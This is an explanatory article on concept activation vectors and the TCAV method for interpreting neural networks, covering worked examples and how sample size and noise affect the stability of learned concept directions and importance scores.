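# Sample size, noise and the reliability of learned concept directions in neural networks

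## What is a concept direction, and how does it explain a prediction?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its methods explain a prediction using ideas that people already have words for. An image classifier converts pixels into a score for each class, and the numbers it computes in between mean little to a human reader. Saliency maps, an older family of methods, mark the pixels that most affect a score. A saliency map of one zebra photograph may show that the animal's flank mattered, but not whether the stripes on the flank mattered, or whether stripes matter for zebras in general. Concept-based methods are designed to measure directly how much "striped" counts towards "zebra".

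The best-known method for explaining a prediction through concepts comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They represented a concept as a direction inside the network, the concept activation vector (CAV), and measured how a class score changes when the network's internal state moves along it. The method requires no retraining, only a trained network and some example images, often just a few dozen. The direction is therefore an estimate from a small sample, and other images would have given a somewhat different one.

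### Activations and directions

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called its activations. A layer with $d$ units produces $d$ numbers per image, so at that layer every image is a point, or vector, in a space of $d$ dimensions. Many vision networks keep a grid of positions with several channels at each position, which Kim and colleagues flatten into one long vector. We write $h(x)$ for the activation vector of image $x$ at the chosen layer, and $g_k$ for everything the network does after that layer to compute the score of class $k$, so the image's score for that class is $g_k(h(x))$.

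Suppose that photographs of striped things mostly land in one part of this space and other photographs elsewhere. A linear classifier separates the two groups with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The weights form a vector perpendicular to the boundary, called the normal vector. Kim and colleagues used this vector, pointing towards the striped side, as the CAV.

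A shorter route skips the classifier. Take a concept set of $n$ images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that show the concept, and a reference set of $N$ random or contrasting images $z_1,\dots,z_N$. The difference of means is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h(z_j),$$

an arrow from the centre of the reference activations to the centre of the concept activations. The two routes need not give the same arrow, and they differ in how well they cope with noisy examples.

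The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a network represents a concept as a single direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its popularity partly to word embeddings, where the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman". The survey also collects counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can describe. Whether a feature appears linear also depends heavily on how it is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black from white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99%. The survey concludes that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a particular model, layer, feature definition and dataset. A CAV specifies all four,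 so it is well defined, but a concept with a good CAV at one layer may not have a good one at the next.

For images, the evidence supports concept directions that hold within one kind of image. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, examined 46 vision encoders (networks that turn an image into a vector) and changes such as two to three or clean to dirty. They matched images before and after a change and checked whether the displacements between their vectors pointed the same way. Their direction is the average displacement over the matched pairs, which equals the difference of means because each image belongs to exactly one pair. Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits, the displacements agreed better than chance in 99.1% of tests. A direction from one kind of image carried over to another, such as from digits to raised fingers, in only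 52.2%. This limited transfer matters because analysts often fit a CAV on one kind of image (striped textures) and apply it to another (zebras). Sonthalia and colleagues also warn that a linear classifier can separate two groups well even where no consistent direction leads from one to the other.

### The TCAV procedure

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) turns the direction into a number for a whole class. In the tutorial for Captum, an open-source interpretability library, the concept set holds 120 striped textures, and each reference set holds 120 random photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. Another 50 photographs show zebras. The concept images need not come from the network's own training data, but labelling them takes effort. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, put the average at 50 examples per concept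 in Broden, a widely used source. Random images take almost no effort to collect, so the analyst can usually choose their number, $N$, while the number of concept images, $n$, is usually limited to what already exists.

The network processes both sets up to the chosen layer, and the analyst fits the CAV $v$ to the resulting activations. Then come the zebras. For each zebra image, the network's gradient $\nabla g_k(h(x))$ records how fast the zebra score would rise if each activation grew slightly while the others stayed put. The dot product of this gradient with the CAV multiplies matching entries and adds them up, which gives the concept sensitivity:

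$$S(x) = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h(x) + \epsilon v) - g_k(h(x))}{\epsilon}.$$

A small step towards "striped" raises the image's zebra score if $S(x)$ is positive and lowers it if $S(x)$ is negative. Kim and colleagues scale the CAV to length one, which changes the size of $S(x)$ but not its sign.

The last step is to count signs. With $X_k$ for the set of zebra images, the TCAV score is

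$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|},$$

the fraction of zebras with positive sensitivity. A score near 1 means that the concept almost always pushes towards the class, a score near 0 that it almost always pushes away, and a score near 0.5 that it has no consistent effect. Each image contributes a 1 or a 0, however large or small its sensitivity.

In Captum's tutorial, the score for stripes was 0.98 or 1 at all three layers tested in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with both reference sets, so at most one zebra image in fifty lacked a positive sensitivity. (The tutorial averages gradients along a path to the input instead of using the plain gradient above.) Captum also reports a measure that reflects the size of the sensitivities. At one layer, this measure fell from 2.20 to 1.08 when the second reference set replaced the first, while the score stayed at 1.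 Kim and colleagues found the expected links between stripes and zebras and between red and fire engines, but also an unwelcome one between the concept "female" and the class "apron". With only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they also found that arms mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

There is a catch, which Kim and colleagues pointed out themselves: a set of randomly chosen images also yields a CAV, and so a score. Their remedy was repetition. The analyst draws $s$ different reference sets, fits a CAV with each, computes the scores $T_1,\dots,T_s$ and averages them:

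$$T_{\text{multi}} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} T_j .$$

This is multi-run TCAV. Wenkmann and Garreau analyse a version that splits one pool of random images into $s$ non-overlapping reference sets and then applies a significance test.

### A worked example

Take a layer with only two units. Two striped images have activations $(4, 0)$ and $(6, 2)$, with mean $(5, 1)$. Two reference images have $(2, 3)$ and $(4, 1)$, with mean $(3, 2)$. The difference of means is

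$$v = (5, 1) - (3, 2) = (2, -1).$$

Suppose the rest of the network computes the zebra score as the product of the two activations, $g(a_1, a_2) = a_1 a_2$. The gradient is then $(a_2, a_1)$, and the concept sensitivity is $2a_2 - a_1$. For a second run, take a fresh reference set with activations $(1, 3)$ and $(5, 2)$. Its mean is $(3, 2.5)$, so the CAV becomes $(2, -1.5)$. Five zebra images give these results:

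| Zebra | Activation | Gradient | Sensitivity, first CAV | Sensitivity, second CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | 5 | 4.5 |
| B | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 3 | 2.5 |
| C | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| D | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | 1 | −0.5 |
| E | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | −2 | −4 |

We can check the entry for zebra A by hand. Moving its activation by 0.01 times the first CAV changes it from $(1, 3)$ to $(1.02, 2.99)$. The score rises from 3 to 3.0498, a rate of $0.0498/0.01$, or about 5.

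The first run has four positive signs out of five, for a TCAV score of 0.8, and the second has three, for a score of 0.6. Multi-run TCAV with $s = 2$ gives 0.7. The two runs differ only on zebra D, whose sensitivity is close enough to zero that a small change in the CAV can flip its sign.

The gradient in this example varies between zebras because $g$ contains a product. If the rest of the network were linear, say $g = 3a_1 + a_2$, the gradient would be $(3, 1)$ for every zebra, all five sensitivities would equal 5 under the first CAV, and the score would be exactly 1. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, proved that the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1 if everything after the layer is linear, with or without a constant term. In ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, three common families of image classifier, only fully connected layers follow the last pooling step, so for a given CAV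 the score at that point is the same with fifty zebras as with one.

### Readable and used

A CAV can fail to explain a prediction even when it captures the concept perfectly. In the two-unit layer, the rule $2a_1 - a_2 > 7.5$ separates the striped images from the first two reference images without error, so the concept is readable there. Suppose the rest of the network instead computes the zebra score as $g = a_1 + 2a_2$. The gradient is $(1, 2)$ everywhere, and its dot product with the CAV's direction, $(2, -1)$, is zero. The stripes are as readable as before, but a step towards them doesn't change the zebra score. The TCAV score is 0 because no sensitivity exceeds zero. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) note in *α-TCAV* that negative and zero sensitivities both produce this score.

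Schnoor and colleagues use the accuracy of the linear classifier to judge whether a layer encodes the concept, and the sensitivities to judge whether the prediction uses it. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy at each layer on held-out images. The linear classifiers identified colours accurately throughout the network, while their accuracy for objects and people improved in the later layers. These results show where the information is available, but not whether or how the network uses it.

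The gap between the information that can be read from a network and the information it uses can be wide. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can read an object's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana, from a vision encoder's response to greyscale images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that readable information may be left over from earlier processing and go unused. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied two vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. They estimated that the model had encoded the visual evidence it needed in 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's. These estimates rely on an imperfect classifier, but even the lower bounds, 77.5% and 61.0%, make up most of the errors.

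Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend testing whether a network uses information by removing or changing it and checking whether later computation changes as expected. Concept sensitivity is a mild version of this test, since it measures how the prediction would respond to an infinitesimal change. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) assigns each concept two directions, one for locating it in an image and another for how the prediction responds when its presence varies, whereas TCAV uses a single vector $v$ for both.

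Kim and colleagues checked their TCAV scores against a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the image. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the image, and TCAV gave the image concept a high score. For cucumbers, networks relied more on the image when the captions they were trained on were less reliable, and the image concept's score rose too. This is decent evidence that sensitivities can track how much a network uses a concept, though a printed word is an unusually clear-cut concept.

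### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

An embedding is a vector that a network computes for a whole input, ideally so that related inputs end up close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\|u\|\,\|w\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The two CAVs in the worked example have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but still gave scores of 0.8 and 0.6. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, places images and texts in one shared embedding space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained its image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Each training step took 32,768 pairs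 and adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lower that of mismatched ones. To classify a new image, CLIP embeds the name of each class as text and picks the one most similar to the image. It matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that network was trained on. The similarity between an image and the word "striped" can likewise serve as a concept score, without a concept set or any fitting. Methods that work like this are called similarity-based. CAVs can also describe CLIP itself. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted them in its image encoder and replaced the class score with the cosine similarity between a zebra image and the text "a photo of a zebra".

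### Where the variation comes from

A TCAV score can change for several reasons. One is the draw of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau describe an analyst who gets 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and reaches opposite conclusions about the same network. Label errors also matter, since a single mislabelled image supplies a thirtieth of the concept mean in a difference of means with $n = 30$. The score can also depend on the probe dataset, from which the examples come. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which CAVs for the same concept from different datasets had low cosine similarity. The choice of layer matters too. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) gives examples of ImageNet classes, including "car wheel" and "lionfish", for which the score of at least one concept is inconsistent across layers. Finally, the score can differ between training runs of the same architecture. Rahman, Islam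 and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, compared skin-cancer classifiers that shared an architecture but were trained with different random seeds. The rank correlation between their TCAV results across concepts averaged only 0.318, where 1 would mean the same ordering every time. Some of that disagreement may be sampling noise in the CAVs, but some may be a real difference between the networks, which extra concept images would not remove.

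## How much does a learned direction change when the examples are redrawn?

Two analysts each compute a CAV for "striped" at the same layer of the same network. Each uses 50 striped images and 50 random ones, and they share no images. Their CAVs will differ, perhaps by a few degrees, perhaps by more than 45. The size of the difference depends on how widely the images in each set scatter around their average, compared with the distance between the two averages. For the difference of means, a short calculation predicts the difference from these quantities. Logistic regression has no such simple formula, but Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how it behaves when the reference set is very large.

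### The variance of a difference of means

Imagine that an analyst redraws both sets many times and computes a CAV $v$ each time. Every coordinate of $v$ then varies around some average. The CAV variance, $V$, is the sum of these variances over all $d$ coordinates, which is also the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the CAV's covariance matrix:

$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}(v_k) = \mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\|v - \mathbb{E}[v]\|^2 .$$

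The last expression gives $V$ as the average squared distance between one analyst's CAV and the average CAV, so $V$ is zero only if every redraw gives the same vector.

To find $V$ for the difference of means, start with one coordinate. If a single concept image has variance $\sigma_k^2$ there, the mean of $n$ independent concept images has variance $\sigma_k^2/n$. The mean of $N$ reference images, each with variance $\tau_k^2$, has variance $\tau_k^2/N$. Subtracting one mean from the other does not subtract their variances: independent errors add up whatever the sign in front of them. The coordinate therefore has variance $\sigma_k^2/n + \tau_k^2/N$, and summing over all coordinates gives

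$$V = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_x)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_z$ are the covariance matrices of single concept and reference activations. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derived the full matrix version, $\Sigma_x/n + \Sigma_z/N$. The formula is exact for any $n$ and $N$, and the activations need not follow a bell curve. The images do have to be independent draws, though. Ten photographs of the same striped shirt contribute little more than one.

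Each trace is a measure of per-example noise, the average squared distance between one image's activation vector and the mean of all images of its kind. Suppose that both traces equal the same number $T$, and that the analyst has 50 concept images and no way to get more. The variance then depends on $N$ as follows:

| Reference images, $N$ | Concept term, $T/50$ | Reference term, $T/N$ | CAV variance, $V$ |
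|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0200 T | 0.0200 T | 0.0400 T |
| 500 | 0.0200 T | 0.0020 T | 0.0220 T |
| 5,000 | 0.0200 T | 0.0002 T | 0.0202 T |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0200 T | 0.000001 T | 0.0200 T |

Increasing the number of reference images from 50 to a million halves the variance, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the first few hundred. At $N = 500$, adding a 51st concept image lowers $V$ about 98 times as much as adding a 501st reference image. Concept images are probably often more alike than random photographs, which would make $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_x)$ the smaller trace. Extra reference images would then keep helping for longer, but no value of $N$ removes the concept term.

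Wenkmann and Garreau treat the concept images as fixed, so the concept term drops out of their formula, leaving $V = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)/N$. They advise analysts who need a stable direction, rather than a stable TCAV score, to use the difference of means with as many reference images as possible, since doubling $N$ halves the variance. The variance does halve if the analyst reruns the method with the same striped images, but it falls by less if another team uses its own striped images. With $n = 50$ in the table above, doubling $N$ from 500 to 1,000 lowers the total variance by less than 5%.

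### From variance to angle

A variance of 0.02 is hard to interpret on its own because $V$ is in squared units of activation. A CAV that is twice as long has four times the variance, even if its direction is equally stable. We need the size of $V$ relative to the true difference between the two kinds of image.

Let $\delta$ be the vector from the true mean of all possible reference images to the true mean of all possible concept images, and let $D$ be its length. One analyst obtains $v = \delta + e$ and the other $v' = \delta + e'$, where the errors $e$ and $e'$ are independent, average out to zero and have expected squared length $V$. Multiplying out the dot product gives

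$$v \cdot v' = \delta\cdot\delta + \delta\cdot e' + e\cdot\delta + e\cdot e' .$$

The last three terms average to zero, which leaves $D^2$. The expected squared length of each CAV is $D^2 + V$. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate cosine similarity of the two CAVs:

$$\cos(v, v') \approx \frac{D^2}{D^2 + V}.$$

The approximation replaces the average of the ratio with the ratio of the averages. It works well when the noise is spread over many activations, because random errors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true direction $\delta$. By the same steps, each CAV's cosine with $\delta$ is about the square root of the cosine between two CAVs, so a CAV is closer to the true direction than to another CAV of the same quality.

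Suppose, as a made-up example, that the per-example noise is $50D^2$ in both sets. A typical image is then about seven times as far from the mean of its own kind as the two means are from each other.

| $n = N$ | $V$ | Cosine between two CAVs | Angle between them | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10D^2$ | 0.09 | 85° | 0.30 |
| 50 | $2D^2$ | 0.33 | 71° | 0.58 |
| 500 | $0.2D^2$ | 0.83 | 34° | 0.91 |

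With 50 images in each set, the two analysts from the start of this section would get CAVs 71° apart, a cosine of 0.33. Unlimited reference images would raise the cosine only to 0.5, because the 50 concept images alone contribute a variance of $D^2$.

Such unstable directions can still classify images well. Suppose the noise in this illustration follows a bell curve and is spread evenly over 1,000 activations. Its standard deviation along any one direction is then only $0.22D$. An analyst who sorts new images by their position along the CAV, with a threshold halfway between the two groups, would be right about 75% of the time with CAVs from 10 images per set, 90% with 50 and 98% with 500. So both analysts could report 90% accuracy for directions 71° apart. High accuracy on held-out images suggests that the layer separates the concept, but it's weak evidence that the direction would change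 little if the examples were redrawn.

The comparison also changes if the analysts share their concept images. Repeated TCAV runs usually redraw only the reference set, so every run contains the same error from the same concept images, and this shared error counts as agreement. Write $V_x$ for the concept term of the variance and $V_z$ for the reference term. The cosine between two runs is then about

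$$\frac{D^2 + V_x}{D^2 + V_x + V_z}.$$

In the illustration with $n = 50$ and $N = 500$, the CAVs from two runs have a cosine of 0.95 if the runs share their concept images and 0.48 if they use separate ones. Each CAV's cosine with the true direction is 0.69. A cosine of 0.95 between reruns that share concept images is therefore mainly evidence that $N$ is large enough. The two CAVs in the earlier worked example, which had a cosine of 0.98, also shared both of their striped images.

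An analyst can estimate the agreement without repeating anything. Because the squared length of a CAV is $D^2 + V$ on average, the cosine to expect between two fully independent CAVs is roughly

$$1 - \frac{\hat V}{\|v\|^2},$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance formula with each trace estimated from the images at hand. The two-unit example shows the steps. The striped activations $(4,0)$ and $(6,2)$ have a sample variance of 2 in each coordinate, so their trace is 4. The four reference activations $(2,3)$, $(4,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(5,2)$ have sample variances of 3.33 and 0.92, a trace of 4.25. Hence $\hat V = 4/2 + 4.25/4 = 3.06$. The CAV from all six images is $(5,1) - (3,2.25) = (2,-1.25)$, with squared length 5.56, and the expected agreement is $1 - 3.06/5.56$, or about 0.45. With six images and two units this is a very rough figure, but it is a long way from 0.98. The formula also implies that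 noise makes a CAV longer on average, so a long CAV from a small sample is not by itself a sign of a strong concept.

### Logistic regression with a growing reference set

Many analysts fit a classifier instead of subtracting means. Logistic regression assigns each activation vector $w$ a probability of being a concept example,

$$P(\text{concept} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \cdot w)}},$$

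with an intercept $\alpha$ and a weight vector $\beta$. The fitting procedure looks for the values that make the correct labels most probable, after subtracting a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\beta\|^2$ that discourages large weights. The fitted $\beta$ is the CAV. No closed formula exists for it, so we cannot simply add up variances as before.

Wenkmann and Garreau instead studied what happens when the $n$ concept images stay the same and the number $N$ of random images grows without limit. This resembles practice, since concept images are scarce and random ones plentiful. As $N$ grows, the intercept drifts towards minus infinity, because a classifier that answers "reference" to everything is almost always right when, for example, only 50 images in a million show the concept. But Art Owen showed in 2007 that the weights of logistic regression without a penalty can still settle on a finite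 vector, and Wenkmann and Garreau extended the analysis to the penalised version.

Their theorem rests on four assumptions. The reference images must surround the average concept image, meaning that in every direction from that average, at least some fixed share of the reference distribution lies beyond some fixed distance. The intercept must fall at a particular rate, such that $N e^{\alpha_N}$ approaches a constant. The fitted weights $\beta_N$ must approach a single fixed vector $\beta_\infty$. Finally, extreme reference activations must be rare enough that certain exponentially weighted averages stay finite. Under these conditions,

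$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \;\to\; \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

so for large $N$ the CAV scatters around its limit in a bell-shaped cloud whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. A further technical condition, which stops rare extreme draws from dominating the average, turns this into a statement about the variance: $V$ is approximately $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/N$. Ten times as many reference images give a tenth of the variance, and a typical error about a third as large.

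The third assumption already contains the claim that the CAV converges. The theorem adds the speed of convergence and the shape of the scatter. Wenkmann and Garreau checked the assumptions on their data, though a finite sample cannot fully confirm a statement about a limit.

The limit $\beta_\infty$ belongs to one particular concept set. Rearranging an equation from the proof gives

$$\beta_\infty = \frac{n}{\lambda}\left(\bar x - \tilde z\right), \qquad \tilde z = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z\,e^{\beta_\infty \cdot Z}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta_\infty \cdot Z}]},$$

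where $\bar x$ is the mean of the concept activations and $Z$ is the activation vector of a random reference image. The vector $\tilde z$ is a weighted mean of the reference activations, in which images that look more like the concept count for more. With unlimited reference images, then, logistic regression also ends up with a difference between two means, only with a reweighted reference set. The concept images affect it through their number and their mean and in no other way. A second analyst with 50 other striped images has a different $\bar x$ and converges to a different limit. As with the difference of means, a larger $N$ brings each analyst closer to their own limit, while the gap between the limits stays.

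### Measured variances

To test the $1/N$ prediction, Wenkmann and Garreau varied $N$ from 10 to 300. At each value they computed 50 CAVs, each with a fresh reference set, measured their variance, and repeated the procedure ten times. They tested the image concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet-50 and other image classifiers, in CLIP's image encoder, and in the vision layers of LLaVA-1.5. For text, they used adjectives as concepts in a film-review classifier built on the language model BERT and in a small chat model, SmolLM2. For tabular data, they used "male" and "female" as concepts in a network that predicts income from census records.

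In every setting, the variance fell as $N$ grew. For most of them, Wenkmann and Garreau also fitted a curve of the form $a/N + b$, in which $b$ is a floor that more reference images would not lower. These are the curves for logistic regression in the image and text models, with the variances that they imply at both ends of the range:

| Model and layer | Fitted curve | $V$ at $N = 10$ | $V$ at $N = 300$ | $N$ at which $a/N = b$ |
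|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 77 |
| ResNet-50, layer3 | 5.58/N + 0.0643 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 87 |
| CLIP, layer 4 | 6.72/N + 0.0788 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 85 |
| CLIP, layer 8 | 4.81/N + 0.0731 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 66 |
| BERT, layer 2 | 4.02/N + 0.121 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 33 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 4.27/N + 0.0958 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 45 |

Between $N = 10$ and $N = 300$, the fitted variance falls by a factor of about 4 to 7.5, whereas it would fall by a factor of 30 if it were exactly proportional to $1/N$. In ResNet-50's layer2, the floor, the part of the variance that doesn't shrink as $N$ grows, makes up more than half of the variance once $N$ exceeds 77. Increasing the reference set there from 100 to 300 examples lowers the variance by 29%, compared with 67% if the variance were proportional to $1/N$.

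Taken literally, a floor above zero contradicts the theorem, in which the variance vanishes as $N$ grows. The floor seems to come from logistic regression itself. The choice of concept images can't explain it, since the concept set stayed the same while the reference sets changed. The images and the network don't seem to explain it either, because the difference of means gives a much lower floor. Its fitted curves in ResNet-50 are $7.24/N + 0.0106$ at layer2 and $4.13/N + 0.00000003$ at layer3, so its floor is about a tenth as high as logistic regression's at layer2 and practically absent at layer3.

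The most likely explanation is that $N = 300$ is still too small for the theorem's limit to be a good approximation. A vision layer has hundreds or thousands of activations, so a flat boundary can usually separate a few hundred reference images from the concept images perfectly. The choice of CAV then depends heavily on the penalty, whereas in the theorem's limit the reference images surround the concept mean. If the variance falls more slowly than $1/N$ over this range, fitting $a/N + b$ will give a positive $b$ even without a true floor. Wenkmann and Garreau note that some settings converge more slowly. Random steps in the fitting procedure could also contribute, although changing the random starting point made almost no difference in their tests on the census data. Tests with several thousand reference images would show whether the variance levels off or keeps falling.

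These experiments only partly support the claim that variance decays as $1/N$. For the difference of means, the law is exact by derivation and fits well in the image and text models. For logistic regression, more reference images reduce the variance throughout the tested range, but beyond about a hundred they reduce it much less than the law predicts, so extrapolating from $a/N$ alone overestimates the direction's stability.

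The reference sets came from a pool of 1,000 images, so the measured variance describes scatter around the CAV of that pool, and the pool is itself a sample. For the difference of means, scatter between pools would add about 30% to the reference term at $N = 300$. $V$ also depends on the length of the CAV, so different settings should be compared with care. In the census tests, for example, a stronger penalty lowered the variance of logistic-regression CAVs, but it also shortens the weight vector, which lowers $V$ even if the direction is no steadier. The choice of layer and the scaling of the activations changed the variance too, and Wenkmann and Garreau recommend recalculating the required $N$ for each new architecture, layer or implementation. The value of $N$ at which $a/N$ equals $b$ does not depend on the CAV's overall scale, so the last column of the table is safer to compare across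 models than the others.

### Varying the concept set

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the effect of $n$, the number of concept examples, separately. They kept the procedure for the reference set the same, drew concept sets of different sizes from one pool, and measured the variance again. The variance generally fell as $n$ increased in ResNet-50, CLIP, the census network and the BERT classifier, as the concept term $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_x)/n$ predicts. They report this trend without fitted coefficients, so the tests don't establish whether one extra concept image reduces the variance as much as ten extra reference images or a hundred.

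Tests that redraw subsets from a fixed pool probably make large concept sets look more stable than they are. Concept pools are small, like the 120 striped images in Captum's *TCAV Image* tutorial. Any two subsets of 100 images from that pool share at least 80, so their CAVs agree partly because they come from the same photographs. For the difference of means, if each subset is drawn without repeats, the measured variance due to the concept images is the true variance multiplied by about $1 - n/120$, where $n$ is the subset size. That is half the true value at $n = 60$ and a sixth at $n = 100$. At $n = 120$ every subset is the whole pool, so the measured variance is zero, even though 120 newly collected striped images would still give a different CAV.

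Wenkmann and Garreau add that a larger concept set reduces sampling noise but does not make the images better examples of the concept. Five hundred photographs of zebras labelled "striped" would give a stable direction, but that direction might well represent zebras rather than stripes.

### Split-half agreement

To avoid overlapping images, the analyst can randomly split both the concept set and the reference set in half, fit one CAV to the first half of each set and another to the second, and compute the cosine between the two CAVs. Because the halves share no images, the errors from the concept images are independent as well. Averaging the cosine over several random splits gives a steadier figure.

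This figure, call it $r$, understates the stability of the full CAV, since each half has only half the examples and therefore twice the variance. For the difference of means, the angle formula provides the correction. If $r = D^2/(D^2 + 2V)$, then two independent CAVs of full size should agree at

$$R = \frac{D^2}{D^2 + V} = \frac{2r}{1 + r}.$$

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to estimate a questionnaire's reliability from the correlation between its two halves. For example, a split-half cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an agreement of 0.67 between full-size CAVs.

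Two studies of language models from late 2026 report agreement of this kind. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) computed differences of means for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, from stories written by other language models. With only 8 stories for each side of a pair, two independent vectors for the same pair had a typical cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. With 128 stories per side, it was 0.91 to 0.93. The angle formula predicts this increase. The figures for 8 stories fix the ratio of $V$ to $D^2$, and dividing that ratio by 16 gives a predicted cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, matching the measured range. The figures also imply per-example noise of roughly $5D^2$ on each side, about a tenth of the made-up value in the illustration above. Photographs may require a quite different number of examples, since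 image concepts may not be as clean as these purpose-written stories.

Scherbakov and colleagues also found that classification improves well before the direction stabilizes. They measured classification by the probability that a vector ranks a random story about the concept above a random story about its opposite, where 0.5 is guessing. With 8 stories per side, this probability was already 0.81 to 0.93, while independently built vectors were still more than 60° apart.

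Vectors from two separate halves of the full collection, with 500 stories per side in each half, agreed at 0.994 to 0.995, higher than the roughly 0.98 that the smaller samples would predict. The halves kept each story together with its counterpart, which starts from the same setup but differs in the concept. Subtracting one mean from the other cancels whatever the two stories share, which leaves less noise. By the same formula, pairing reduced the variance to about a quarter, as much as quadrupling the number of unpaired stories would. Matched images, such as the same shirt with and without stripes, might reduce noise in the same way.

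The number of examples needed varied considerably between concepts. Truthfulness versus lying and egoism versus altruism were among the slowest 5% of pairs to converge in all three models. Pairs tended to converge more slowly when their two sides used similar words, which fits the formula if similar texts have means that lie close together, making $D$ small. In small pilots, how well a vector from 8 stories classified new ones was a good predictor of which pairs would end up with stable directions.

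The other study, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026), found a less reassuring split-half reliability of about 0.70 in the middle layers. It built vectors for mathematical concepts such as "group" and "metric space" from 35 to 90 texts each, subtracting the mean over all concepts from each concept's mean. If 0.70 is the raw cosine between halves, vectors built from two separate full-size sets of texts would have a cosine of about 0.82.

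Gangloff points out that sampling noise limits the cosine that any single concept can show. Noise pulls the measured cosine between independently estimated vectors towards zero. Two concepts with the same true direction, each with a reliability of 0.82, would have a measured cosine of about 0.82 instead of 1. A low cosine between two concept activation vectors (CAVs) is therefore ambiguous until the analyst knows how much each one changes when its examples are redrawn. Comparisons between layers can err in the opposite direction. Gangloff used the same texts at every layer, so the vectors shared sampling noise, which can make a concept's geometry look more consistent across layers than it is.

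## Why can the importance score stay unstable after the direction has settled?

Most analysts report a TCAV score rather than a CAV, and extra reference images don't always stabilize the score as much as they stabilize the direction. The concept sensitivity, which is computed from the CAV and then used to compute the score, settles at the same rate as the CAV. The instability arises in the next step, when TCAV keeps only the sign of each sensitivity.

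### Sensitivity settles with the direction

An input's gradient $u = \nabla g_k(h(x))$ doesn't depend on the concept or reference images. If the CAV $v$ varies between redraws, the sensitivity $u \cdot v$ varies around an average $\mu$ with variance

$$\tau^2 = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(v)\, u \;\le\; \|u\|^2\, V .$$

So when the CAV variance $V$ falls as $1/N$, $\tau^2$ does too. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that for logistic regression, under the conditions of their theorem on CAVs, the sensitivity for any fixed input follows a bell curve around its limit, with variance that shrinks as $1/N$. They measured the same decline on a zebra photograph, and larger concept sets generally lowered the variance of the sensitivity too.

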